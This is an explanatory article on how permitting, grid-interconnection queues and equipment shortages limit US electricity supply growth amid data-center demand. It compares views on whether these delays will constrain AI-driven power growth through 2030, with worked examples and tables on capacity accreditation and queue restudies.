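# Permitting, Grid Connection and Equipment Shortages as Limits on the Growth of Electricity Supply

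## How a new power supply is planned, approved and built

Adding to a country's electricity supply means building power plants, the lines that carry their output and the equipment that connects both to customers. It also requires permission, which in the United States comes from several separate bodies. A project can spend years on applications and grid studies, or waiting for a factory to make a turbine. This is an expansion delay, meaning time lost to rules, procedures or factories at full capacity, as distinct from a resource limit, which is a lack of fuel, sunlight, land or workable technology.

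For most of the past two decades, these delays drew little attention outside the industry because US electricity use hardly grew. Data centers, which house the computers that run AI models and other online services, changed that between 2024 and 2026. Their developers want hundreds of megawatts at a single site, often within two years. Analysts disagree about how much the delays will slow the growth of the electricity supply and of whatever depends on it.

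### Power, energy and the grid

Power is the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment. Energy is power multiplied by time. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt supplied continuously for a year gives 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy.

Forecasts of data-center demand use either terawatt-hours of energy or gigawatts of power, and converting between them requires an assumption about how much of their grid connections data centers use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, projects that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 74 GW. But data centers use only about half of the grid connection they ask for, because they keep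 a margin for breakdowns and maintenance, so the same energy corresponds to about 148 GW of connections. Neither figure measures how much new generation they require.

A transformer at the power plant raises the electricity's voltage, which reduces the energy lost as heat along the line. Transmission lines carry the electricity across the region to substations, where other transformers lower the voltage, and smaller distribution lines take it to homes and shops. A big data center usually has its own substation on the transmission grid instead of using distribution lines. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, and every new plant or large user changes the flows on lines that others own. Engineers therefore model each connection beforehand, including what would happen if a nearby line failed. If the existing equipment couldn't handle the changed flows, the project needs a network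 upgrade, meaning new or larger grid equipment beyond its own site.

### Who decides what

Utilities own most of the lines and sell power to customers, and in many states they own the power plants too. In much of the country, a grid operator runs the regional transmission grid for them. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (2026), in *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand*, expects the fastest growth in the areas of two grid operators: PJM, which covers all or part of 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC, and ERCOT, which covers most of Texas. Grid operators control the connection of both new plants and large loads, which are very large users such as data centers.

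The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, so it approves the rules most grid operators follow. These include the price ceiling in PJM's capacity auction, where plants earn money for promising to be available in a future year. Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* reports that the auction for the year starting in June 2028 reached the FERC-approved ceiling of $325 per megawatt-day but still left the region about 6,800 MW below its reserve target. ERCOT's grid lies entirely within Texas, so most of FERC's authority does not apply to it.

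State commissions set retail rates and decide whether a regulated utility may build a plant and recover the cost from its customers. In most cases, they also decide where a transmission line may run. Federal agencies get involved when a project crosses federal land, needs a federal permit or takes federal money, and they must then complete an environmental review, mainly under the National Environmental Policy Act. Counties and cities control zoning and building permits. A gas plant on private land may need little federal review, while a long transmission line in the West may need approval from all three levels of government.

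### One gas plant and one data center

In July 2021, Entergy Texas, a utility in the southeast of the state, was preparing to seek state approval for a plant at Bridge City that would start in 2026 (Watson 2021, S&P Global). The Orange County Advanced Power Station is a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the exhaust heat to make steam for another. Administrative law judges heard the case and recommended approval, but with a cost cap of $1.37 billion and without the equipment Entergy wanted for burning 30% hydrogen. In its *Order on Rehearing*, the Public Utility Commission of Texas authorized the 1,215 MW plant without the hydrogen equipment.

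Entergy broke ground on April 24, 2023 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Celebrates Increasing Power Generation At Entergy Power Station Groundbreaking*, 2023), 21 months after the plan became public. By November 2025, Entergy said construction was more than 80% complete and expected the plant to serve customers in the summer of 2026. In 2026 it announced "first fire", the first burning of fuel, which is a test before commercial operation. The plan thus allowed five years from its announcement to the start of service, with under two for approval and preparation and just over three for construction.

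Entergy's next two gas plants have a tighter schedule. Texas approved them in September 2025, and they are due to start operating in mid-2028 (Saha, 2025). Work had begun by April 2026 (Offshore Technology, 2026).

Data centers can be built faster, which affects where developers put them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argued in early 2025 that developers care more about how soon a site can get electricity than about the price of power or land. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* links the choice of Texas for gigawatt-scale projects to plentiful gas and lighter regulation.

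Elon Musk's company xAI housed its Colossus 1 data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, so it did not need to construct a building. According to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the wait for grid power was long, so xAI rented mobile gas generators, at a far higher unit cost than a large power plant. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) reports that xAI brought 140 MW online in 122 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, estimates that the site's computing equipment could draw 35 MW in early August 2024, 139 MW three weeks later and 340 MW by July 2025. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, describes the generators in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) as a supplement until the grid could deliver 300 MW, which xAI expected that autumn.

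Colossus is an extreme case. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* says a data center can be operational in two to three years. Even at that pace, a data center will probably be finished before a gas plant whose site was chosen on the same day.

### Steps that overlap, and the critical path

Much of this work can happen at the same time. While the grid operator studies a connection, the developer of a gas plant can apply for permits, arrange a pipeline and order the turbine. Other steps depend on earlier ones, as the developer cannot install the turbine until it arrives. The critical path is the chain of steps that determines when a project finishes, so shortening a step outside it does not make the project finish sooner.

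Some invented round numbers make the point. Let permits take *P* = 2 years, delivery of the turbine *E* = 4 years, installation *C* = 1 year once both are in hand, and the grid connection *G* = 4.5 years. If everything starts on the same day, the plant can deliver power after

*T* = max( max(*P*, *E*) + *C*, *G* ) = max(4 + 1, 4.5) = 5 years.

A reform that halves the permitting time leaves *T* at five years. Halving the turbine's delivery time reduces *T* only to 4.5 years, because the grid connection becomes the critical path. If the developer will not pay for a turbine until the permits are secured, the steps run one after another and take 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 years, so each month cut from permitting shortens the project by a month. Whether faster permitting shortens a project therefore depends partly on how much money the developer is willing to risk before approval.

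At the time of the CSIS paper, the wait for turbines limited how soon a new gas plant could start running. A plant could take as little as a year to build, but manufacturers already had orders running past 2028, so a buyer ordering then was unlikely to get power before 2030.

### Delays that money can relieve, and delays that are rules

Fuel was not the obstacle in that example; CSIS called access to gas at a reasonable price a "nonissue". Newer figures also suggest that gas is not in short supply. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's November *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) reports that the average gas price for power plants fell 9% in the second and third quarters of the year, and forecasts a further drop of 19% in 2027.

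Legal changes alone cannot fix a shortage of factory-made equipment such as transformers. Investment can relieve it if manufacturers believe that orders will last long enough to pay for new production lines. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects bottlenecks to hold back the faster scenarios for data-center growth in the near term, and sees investment in energy equipment and chip making as one reason why growth could be higher after 2030.

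Permit requirements are rules, so a legislature or an agency can change them without building anything. But a developer cannot simply pay for a faster permit, and the people the rules protect will usually resist changes. Delays from grid studies are partly procedural and partly physical. More staff or better software could shorten a study, but the study may show that the project needs a transformer, which the developer must then wait for a factory to make.

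### Rated and accredited capacity

A plant's rated capacity is the most it can produce under good conditions. For planning, grid operators give each kind of plant an accredited capacity, the part of its rated capacity that they count on when supply is tightest. The two figures differ enough that the measured growth of the power supply depends on which one is used.

PJM simulates shortages and estimates how much energy customers would go without. It then calculates how much a small addition of, for example, solar panels would reduce that shortfall, and divides the result by the reduction from the same amount of perfectly reliable capacity. The table compares the newest shares, from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, with the previous year's, from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*.

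| 1,000 MW of rated capacity | Share counted, 2028/29 | Share counted, 2029/30 | Accredited capacity, 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, combined cycle | 78% | 75% | 750 MW |
| Solar, panels that follow the sun | 10% | 7% | 70 MW |
| Four-hour battery | 59% | 57% | 570 MW |

Solar scores low because panels produce little on winter mornings and evenings, and PJM expects about 85% of shortage hours to fall in winter in 2027 and close to 99% by 2031. A four-hour battery helps only until it runs down, so a ten-hour battery scores higher, at 76%. Gas plants lose a quarter of their rating, largely because cold weather can interrupt their fuel supply.

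CSIS applied an earlier set of PJM's shares to the whole country. Rated capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but accredited capacity had stagnated and may have fallen, as solar and wind farms replaced coal plants. The adjustment, which CSIS calls rough, probably understates solar's contribution in places where supply is tightest on summer afternoons. Even so, a region can add a lot of rated capacity and still see a fall in its reserve margin, which is the supply a grid holds above its expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak.

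Accreditation does not measure energy output, either. The U.S. Energy Information Administration expects 72 GW of new solar capacity in 2026 and 2027, which would raise solar's share of US generation from 7% in 2025 to nearly 10% in 2027. At PJM's latest accreditation share for solar, that 72 GW would count as about 5 GW.

### How much power data centers want

US electricity use changed little from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *After more than a decade of little change*, 2025). According to the agency, it grew by an average of 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2019 and 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025. In its November outlook, the agency forecast that power-sector generation would rise 2.7% in 2026, partly because of a hot summer, to a record of almost 4,390 TWh, and then 1.2% in 2027. These national rates are modest, but the strain is concentrated in certain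 regions. In February, the agency expected demand in ERCOT to grow by an average of 10% a year through 2027.

Worldwide, AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. The figure assumes that all the chips run at full power, including any not yet installed. IEA puts the measured energy use of all data centers, including those not used for AI, at 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 GW, and projects 950 TWh in 2030.

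Smith and colleagues estimate that U.S. data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They project 649 TWh for 2030, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The research firm BloombergNEF also arrives at about 12%, according to Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026). This agreement should not inspire too much confidence, because Smith and colleagues base their projection on expected shipments of computer equipment and deliberately leave out any change in the availability of grid power. Their figure is what the machines would use if they all got electricity, and whether they will is in dispute.

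Extrapolations vary more the further ahead they look. In August 2025, EPRI estimated US AI capacity at about 5 GW and said it could exceed 50 GW by 2030. Less than a year later, Ostrovsky wrote that it could reach 100 GW if the trend continued.

Lists of announced projects far exceed what gets built. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects that Stargate, the data-center program of OpenAI and its partners, will pass 9 GW by 2029, but the program had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could together require 50 GW, which the engineering institution IET notes is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. IEA found from satellite images that about a fifth of the US data-center projects planning their own gas plants had started clearing land or building.

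A shortfall in electricity supply will not necessarily cause blackouts. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the consultant Rob Gramlich says that utilities generally refuse to connect customers they cannot reliably serve. A data center may instead wait years for firm service, which is available at all times, or accept non-firm service, which the utility can cut when the grid is strained. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh predicted in the same article that 50 to 60% of data-center projects would miss the one-to-two-year schedule their developers hope for.

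## Three views on whether delays will limit the growth of power

Burke expects some data centers to be late, but that doesn't settle how much the total power supply will grow. Some writers expect slow institutions to limit growth for the rest of the decade. Others think AI companies are rich enough to bypass those institutions by building their own supply. Reformers blame rules that regulators could rewrite, perhaps with help from AI. Almost all agree that the US grid is slow today, but they disagree about whether it will stay slow and how much that matters to a buyer who can afford a private power plant.

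### Slow institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that institutions will slow the effects of AI however good the technology becomes. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* describes a series of speed limits between a new AI capability and its economic impact. Companies have to build products, organizations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation. In lecture slides, Narayanan contrasts an estimate that 40% of US adults use generative AI with one that they use it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

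The central premise of AI as Normal Technology is that most of these limits lie outside the AI systems, so improving the systems does not remove them. A September 2025 guide to the paper adds that its forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. The guide also argues that the remaining bottlenecks are hard to remove because earlier technologies already took the easy gains. Individuals change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, whereas reforming an institution takes collective action and may not happen at all. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are clear.

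Faster paperwork may not help when people are on opposing sides, and a judge still has to decide the case however quickly the lawyers write. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, point out that digital documents did not make US lawsuits cheaper, because each side used the extra material to burden the other. They expect AI to have a similar effect.

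Narayanan and Kapoor take their examples from aviation, medicine and law, but their argument extends easily to electricity because a power project also needs decisions from people who answer to different bodies. One late decision on the critical path is enough to delay the whole project, so the number of decisions matters as well as their speed. If a project needs six decisions, and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving on schedule, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

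Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who is broadly optimistic about AI, argues that limits such as energy, regulation and "institutional sluggishness" will matter more as AI improves. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes him as saying that the stronger AI is, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you".

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, also cites the Baumol-Bowen cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a rising share of the economy. Much of US output already comes from government or sectors it subsidizes, and Cowen doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. Utilities that need a state commission's approval for their investments seem likely to behave the same way, though this is an inference from Cowen's argument.

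The economist Tyler Cowen argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that AI would not bring explosive growth. In an interview for Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, he estimated that AI would raise US growth by half a percentage point, from about 2% a year to 2.5%. He gave the same figure in a keynote that appeared in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), so his estimate had not changed by June 2026.

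The organizations responsible for the grid say it has little spare capacity. CSIS cites repeated warnings of shrinking reserve margins from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, from MISO, which runs the grid in a band of states from Minnesota to Louisiana, and from PJM. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that ERCOT forecasts it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

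CSIS concludes that the country as a whole has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data-center demand needs a matching gigawatt of accredited capacity in the same planning region. Utilities must also replace the capacity they lose when old plants close before they can take on new customers. As recently as 2023, forecasters expected 70 to 100 GW of coal plants to close by 2035. Owners have since postponed many closures, but CSIS expects the pace to pick up again in the mid-2030s. In Northern Virginia, the largest data-center market in the world, waits for power have reached seven years.

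Buyers report the same problem. Dawn quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as worrying about "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Anthropic estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and described the energy system as unprepared for such growth. Both companies would benefit if governments made power easier to get, so their warnings may partly be lobbying. The grid bodies' warnings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because thin reserve margins show that the country needs more supply, not that it can't build more.

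### Rich buyers go around the delays

In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in an Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think." Seven months later, Ostrovsky wrote for Epoch AI that US power supply will probably keep up with data centers.

CSIS treats the stagnation of accredited capacity since 2010 as a sign of weakness. Ostrovsky points out that demand was flat too, and that the inflation-adjusted price of electricity stayed between roughly 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour from 2000 to 2024. If the industry had been trying to expand and failing, prices should have risen. On this reading, the US power industry did not grow because nobody needed it to, so its record is little evidence of how fast it could grow if customers wanted more power.

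The other premise is that these customers can pay. Energy costs little compared with the chips it runs, so Ostrovsky reasons that a company able to buy the chips can probably buy the power. If trends continue, training one leading model could take 10 GW by 2030, more than the roughly 7 GW capacity of the largest US power plant, but a company could split the training across several sites linked by fiber-optic cable.

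SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data-center industries, presented on-site gas generation as the industry's solution to its power shortage in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). According to its later article, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a power plant that can run 1 GW of computing without the grid typically costs about $5 billion, while selling the use of AI models can bring in $100 billion a year from the same gigawatt, at gross margins above 90%. With those returns, a buyer should be willing to pay twice as much for a plant, or accept one that is 30% less efficient, to start sooner.

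That willingness to pay also widens the choice of equipment. A utility wants the cheapest power over several decades, so it prefers large, efficient turbines. An AI company in a hurry can use small engines or fuel cells, which come from other factories. Holbrook and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with off-grid data-center orders of several hundred megawatts in 2025, and 22 a year later. The company can also choose a state where permits are easier to get.

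On-site power used to be harder to finance than a grid connection. A developer could pursue a connection for a few million dollars at most, while a private plant needs billions up front. Holbrook and colleagues think this disadvantage has disappeared, because the grid has no spare capacity for new gigawatt-scale customers. Connecting one now also requires someone to finance about a gigawatt of new generation.

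They count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. But they expect such equipment to power only about 3 GW of US computing at the end of the year. They also describe serious problems with permits, pipelines and labor, so they do not think money removes every obstacle.

SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to the Energy Model from which these numbers come, and the article advertises it throughout. The firm gains if clients believe that on-site power is important and hard to follow. Outsiders cannot easily check its order counts, which rest on project-level tracking that only subscribers see in full. However, the firm's commercial interest does not favor only the optimistic view, since CSIS, which is much more pessimistic about the power supply, uses its data to forecast demand.

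### What a gigawatt of computing is worth

Holbrook and colleagues say that an AI company can earn back the cost of a power plant in 20 days. The division is right. If *K* is the cost of the plant, *R* the yearly revenue from the computing and *m* the gross margin, meaning the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, then

payback in days = 365 × *K* / (*m* × *R*) = 365 × 5 / (0.9 × 100) ≈ 20.

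The $100 billion is the questionable input. It is what a gigawatt "can" earn in a year if a company sells all its output to paying customers at current prices. Companies also use computing for research, training new models and serving free users; Ostrovsky notes that more than 90% of American AI users are on free chatbots. At $100 billion per gigawatt, the roughly 30 GW of AI data centers worldwide at the end of 2025 would earn $3 trillion a year, which is about a tenth of the US economy and far more than AI companies take in.

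The conclusion still holds at much lower revenue, though. Only the top row of the table uses SemiAnalysis's figures. The other rows use invented figures to test how widely the argument applies.

| Revenue per gigawatt per year | Gross margin | Gross profit per year | Time to earn $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 90% | $90 billion | 20 days |
| $50 billion | 80% | $40 billion | 46 days |
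| $20 billion | 50% | $10 billion | 6 months |

Paying double for the plant costs an extra $5 billion, which is worth it if the power arrives earlier by more than the time shown in the right-hand column. Waits for grid power run to several years, so paying double is worthwhile even in the bottom row. Revenue much lower than in that row would barely cover the chips, and the company would have no reason to build the data center.

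Gross profit still overstates the power plant's value, because the calculation credits the plant with everything the computing earns, though the chips and the building are just as necessary. A fairer test is the plant's share of the total investment. Works in Progress reports that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 GW, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. For the whole Stargate program, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) gives $500 billion and 15 to 25 GW, or $20 to $33 billion per gigawatt. If those figures exclude the power plant, adding one at $5 billion per gigawatt would make it 13 to 20% of the total, and doubling its price would raise the total by the same percentage.

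Electricity for a gigawatt used around the clock would cost $1.4 billion a year at the average US household price of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Construction and equipment would cost $33 billion, or $6.7 billion a year when spread over five years. Ostrovsky is therefore right that energy is cheap next to hardware, but the gap is smaller than a 20-day payback suggests.

If a delay comes before a company has bought its chips, the company can buy newer ones later and still earn much of the revenue. Companies lose the most when their chips have already arrived, as in Nadella's example, because chips lose value while they sit idle, or when a rival signs up the customers first.

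The calculation cannot establish how much power all the buyers together can get. A company that pays double for a turbine may only take another company's place in line. The total grows if high prices lead factories to produce more or bring in new suppliers. The number of manufacturers with orders has risen from 12 to 22, which is evidence that this has begun, but they could still deliver fewer megawatts than expected.

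### The institutions can become fast

Works in Progress, a magazine about economic and scientific progress, agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck for AI but blames the way grid operators hand out connections. It argues that the country has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centers. Off-grid power is a stopgap, since grid power is more reliable and, on average, cheaper.

On this view, the rule for connecting power plants to the grid has outlived its purpose, and the commissions that made it could replace it. In the early 2000s, regulators feared that utilities would favor their own plants over those of independent companies, so they required grid operators to take connection requests in order of arrival, at almost no charge. The rule was simple and fair, and the grid had spare capacity. That capacity is now gone, independent companies are thriving, and nearly free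 places in the queue attract developers with no customer and no firm plan.

The magazine's main proposal is to auction early grid-connection studies. A grid operator would still study a large group of projects together each year, but it would also study small fast-track groups throughout the year. Developers in the main group could bid for a fixed number of fast-track places, which would go to the highest bidders. MISO, PJM and SPP, the operator for much of the central plains, have already proposed or adopted fast tracks, but officials choose which projects qualify for them.

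Bids could reflect information that officials lack. Suppose finishing a year sooner would be worth $10 million to each of two developers. One thinks its project has an 80% chance of going ahead, while the other knows that opposition from neighbors has cut its chance to 30%. The first would pay up to about $8 million for a place in the queue and the second only about $3 million, so the place would go to the project more likely to go ahead, and officials wouldn't need to know about the opposition.

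The magazine compares the idea with tradable fishing quotas, which ended a race in which crews caught a whole season's fish in a few days. Just as the quotas did not increase the number of fish, an auction would not by itself add power lines or engineers, but it would get the best projects through sooner. The average wait would fall only if the bidding also drove weak projects out of the queue or the revenue paid for more studies.

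A second proposal is to let new plants start before their network upgrades are ready, on condition that they switch off when the grid is strained. ERCOT does this by default, under a policy called "connect and manage", and Works in Progress credits the policy with much of ERCOT's speed. This is the reformers' best evidence because ERCOT is a large US grid that already works this way. Elsewhere, plants that accept such non-firm service give up capacity payments like those from PJM's auction. To copy ERCOT, other operators would have to abolish those payments and let energy prices rise much higher during shortages, or at least allow plants to upgrade to firm service later.

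Customers could also free up power by using less of it when demand is high. The wholesale cost of running one dryer load can range from below zero to $20, but a household on a fixed rate always pays about 64 cents, so it has no reason to wait for a cheaper hour. Large customers could free up far more power. CFR cites a Duke University report estimating that roughly 100 GW of data centers could connect in the near term without new power plants or network upgrades. Ostrovsky gives a similar estimate of 76 GW if data centers cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down for 22 hours a year. The cuts would have to come during the hours of highest demand, and Ostrovsky suspects that data centers would already be making them if it were easy.

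States have a strong financial reason to press for reform. PJM's electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in a 2025 capacity auction, up from $2.2 billion the year before. According to Works in Progress, connecting just 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or longer would have cut the bill by 63%, to about $5.4 billion.

AI might shorten delays by speeding up studies and reviews, and the prospect of very fast growth could give governments a reason to relax their rules. The research group Forethought has described an "industrial explosion" in which AI directs workers, and later robots, to build factories that build more factories. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debate whether AI that can do most human cognitive work would break with past rates of growth. In a 2023 review of arguments for explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu treat regulation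 as one of the main objections and leave open how strongly governments will respond to AI. They were mainly concerned with rules for AI, but a government that welcomed AI could still take years to approve a power line.

Reform is difficult because the institutions it is meant to speed up must carry it out. Works in Progress acknowledges that grid operators have already raised deposits, required proof of land and begun to study projects in groups, yet the backlog kept growing. It also says that faster connections for power plants would come too late if AI is a race with national security at stake, so it turns to reducing other customers' demand. Kapoor and Narayanan also want institutions to become more capable, but they see "sclerosis in the federal government" and do not assume that a large benefit is enough to cure it.

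### What each view implies for the years to 2030

Few of these authors forecast the power supply in numbers, so their predictions here are partly inferred. Narayanan and Kapoor say that 2027 will look much like 2025, and they decline to draw up scenarios for later decades. Their argument implies that the power supply will grow steadily at close to today's rate, that queues will remain long, and that many data centers will open late or never.

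Data-center demand gives a rough way to test that. If US data centers get all the power that Smith and colleagues project, their use will rise by an average of 76 TWh a year from 2024 to 2030. That increase alone is about 1.7% of the country's generation in 2026, while the U.S. Energy Information Administration forecasts total growth of only 1.2% in 2027. If total growth stays near that rate until 2030, either supply will have fallen short or demand will have been lower than projected. Only a supply shortage would support the view that delays govern growth, and the two explanations may be hard to tell apart. Unplugged chips and rising power prices would point to a shortage, while canceled chip orders would suggest weak demand.

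If buyers can get around the delays, US AI data centers could demand as much as 100 GW by 2030 and get most of it by paying a premium. Grid queues might hardly improve, because the most impatient customers would have left them. Holbrook and colleagues expect computing on on-site power to grow by more than 100% a year for several years, from their figure of 3 GW at the end of 2026. Doubling each year would bring this to 6 GW at the end of 2027, 12 GW at the end of 2028 and 48 GW at the end of 2030. An early failure to double would be evidence against this view.

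The reformers expect that where grid operators adopt auctions or connect-and-manage, waits will fall toward those in Texas and more data centers will accept non-firm service. The effect on total supply would take longer. Entergy needed more than three years to build its plant at Bridge City after breaking ground, so a gas plant that gains a year from a rule change in 2027 might still not run until after 2030. Most of the gains this decade would probably come from solar farms and batteries, which are faster to build, and from flexible data centers, which need no new power plants.

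The predictions are partly compatible. On-site power could spread quickly while grid connections remain slow, then become less attractive once reforms take effect. Supply could also grow rapidly in Texas while delays persist in Northern Virginia.

### The questions of fact that divide them

Much of the dispute comes down to questions that evidence could answer, at least in part.

- How much spare capacity does the grid have? CSIS finds effectively none, while the Duke report finds room for about 100 GW. CSIS is counting what the grid can supply at its peak, and Duke what it could supply if new customers held back at those times. Both can be right, so the answer depends on whether data centers will really accept interruptions.

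- Do studies and queues cause most of the wait, or does physical construction? Works in Progress blames the queue but also cites a survey in which power developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay. An auction for early studies would do little about that.

- How often are permits and lawsuits on the critical path, rather than equipment or the grid connection?

- Do higher prices produce more equipment before 2030, or mostly decide who gets it? The long wait that CSIS described was for turbines from the major manufacturers, and SemiAnalysis has since seen buyers turn to other machines from other factories.

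- Does on-site power avoid the delays or exchange them for different ones? A private plant can do without a grid connection, but it usually needs an air permit and a gas pipeline. The best measure is how much of the 75 GW on order is running on schedule.

- Can AI shorten reviews and grid studies when officials remain responsible for the decision and opponents have AI too? Curl and colleagues doubt it for lawsuits. A grid study contains more calculation and less argument, so it may be a better candidate.

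- How quickly do institutions change when delay becomes expensive? Air traffic control suggests that they may not change for decades, while ERCOT's rules prove that a faster system is possible. Other countries, and the United States in earlier periods of rapid growth, offer further cases.

- How much does the wider economy lose when power arrives late? Cowen expects AI to add only half a percentage point to growth, and energy is just one of the limits on Cowen's list. In the scenarios of explosive growth, output depends on building physical things very quickly, and a wait of several years for power would cost far more.

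## Why new power plants wait to connect to the grid

The median US power project spent 60 months in the interconnection queue in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005, according to Advanced Energy United's *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026). The queue is the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. People in the industry blame the wait on slow studies, a shortage of transmission lines, or a queue filled mostly with speculative projects that hold up the serious ones. These explanations call for different remedies. Hiring engineers would speed up the studies and a higher entry fee would deter speculators, but neither would add the lines that a serious project needs at an overloaded substation.

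### From request to construction

A developer starts by filing a request that gives the plant's site, size and proposed start date. Engineers then run a power-flow study, which models the grid with the new plant running during hours of peak demand. If the plant would overload a line, they choose a network upgrade and estimate its price. The developer pays for the upgrade alone or splits the cost with other developers.

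The developer then decides whether the plant is still worth building. Works in Progress reports that almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. Developers who stay go through a facilities study, which determines how the plant will physically connect to the grid and gives a firmer cost estimate. The process ends with an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets the operating terms and divides the costs. The utility starts work on the upgrades only after this agreement is in place.

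How long the studies take depends partly on whether a plant exceeds 20 MW, the legal threshold for FERC's large-generator procedure. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025) reports a median of 12 months from request to agreement for plants under 5 MW and 18 months for those between 5 and 20 MW. Above 20 MW, the median is about 30 months and barely changes with size. Small plants cause fewer overloads, which probably explains part of the gap. But if physical effects on the grid were the only cause, very large plants should take longer than those just over 20 MW, so procedure seems to cause some of the delay.

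More than half of the wait often comes after the developer signs the connection agreement. The typical plant finished in 2024 took 55 months from request to operation, and the median time from agreement to operation was 35 months, up from 19 months in 2015. The 55- and 35-month figures come from different samples, so the split is rough. Delays are especially long in California, where solar developers have typically needed more than four years after signing. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to permits, power-sales contracts and unfinished transmission lines.

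### How one withdrawal raises the price for the others

A hypothetical example shows why developers fear restudies. Four developers, A to D, each want to connect a 100 MW plant at a substation with room for only 100 MW. Connecting more than that requires upgrades costing $60 million, which the grid operator divides equally among the projects. A can pay up to $40 million, B $25 million, C $18 million and D $16 million. Then D loses the lease on its land.

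| Study | Projects left | Upgrade needed | Cost to each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A, B, C, D | Yes | $15 million | D loses its land and withdraws |
| First restudy | A, B, C | Yes | $20 million | C withdraws |
| Second restudy | A, B | Yes | $30 million | B withdraws |
| Third restudy | A | No | Nothing | A signs |

All four developers could afford the original price. One withdrawal led to two more, and the substation gained 100 MW of new plants instead of 400 MW. If each restudy took six months, A was also delayed by a year and a half. In the statistics, B, C and D are listed as withdrawn, just like developers who never meant to build.

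When a project withdraws, the bills of the remaining projects rise less in a larger group. If *n* projects share a cost equally, each remaining bill rises by 1/(*n* − 1), which is 33% in a group of four and 2.6% in a group of 40. Under the older practice of studying projects one at a time, the project that pushed the substation past its limit received the whole $60 million bill. If it left, the bill passed to the next project in line.

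Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm whose bill for grid upgrades rose from $33.5 million to $99 million in a restudy after the farm was already operating.

### What Berkeley Lab counts

The standard statistics on the queue come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual *Queued Up* series. The lab and a data company, Interconnection.fyi, standardize the lists that grid operators and utilities publish and fill some gaps with unpublished data. The edition with data to the end of 2025 covers the seven regional grid operators and 50 other areas, which together hold about 98% of US generating capacity.

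| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Capacity in the queue, end of 2023 (the peak) | Nearly 2,600 GW |
| Capacity in the queue, end of 2025 | 2,061 GW |
| Part of the 2025 total with a draft or signed agreement | 536 GW |
| Capacity withdrawn during 2025 | More than 750 GW |
| Median time from request to agreement, 2025 | Well over 3 years |
| Median time from request to operation, 2025 | More than 5 years |
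| Capacity requested in 2000–2020 and operating by the end of 2025 | 13% |
| Capacity requested in 2000–2020 and withdrawn by the end of 2025 | 75% |

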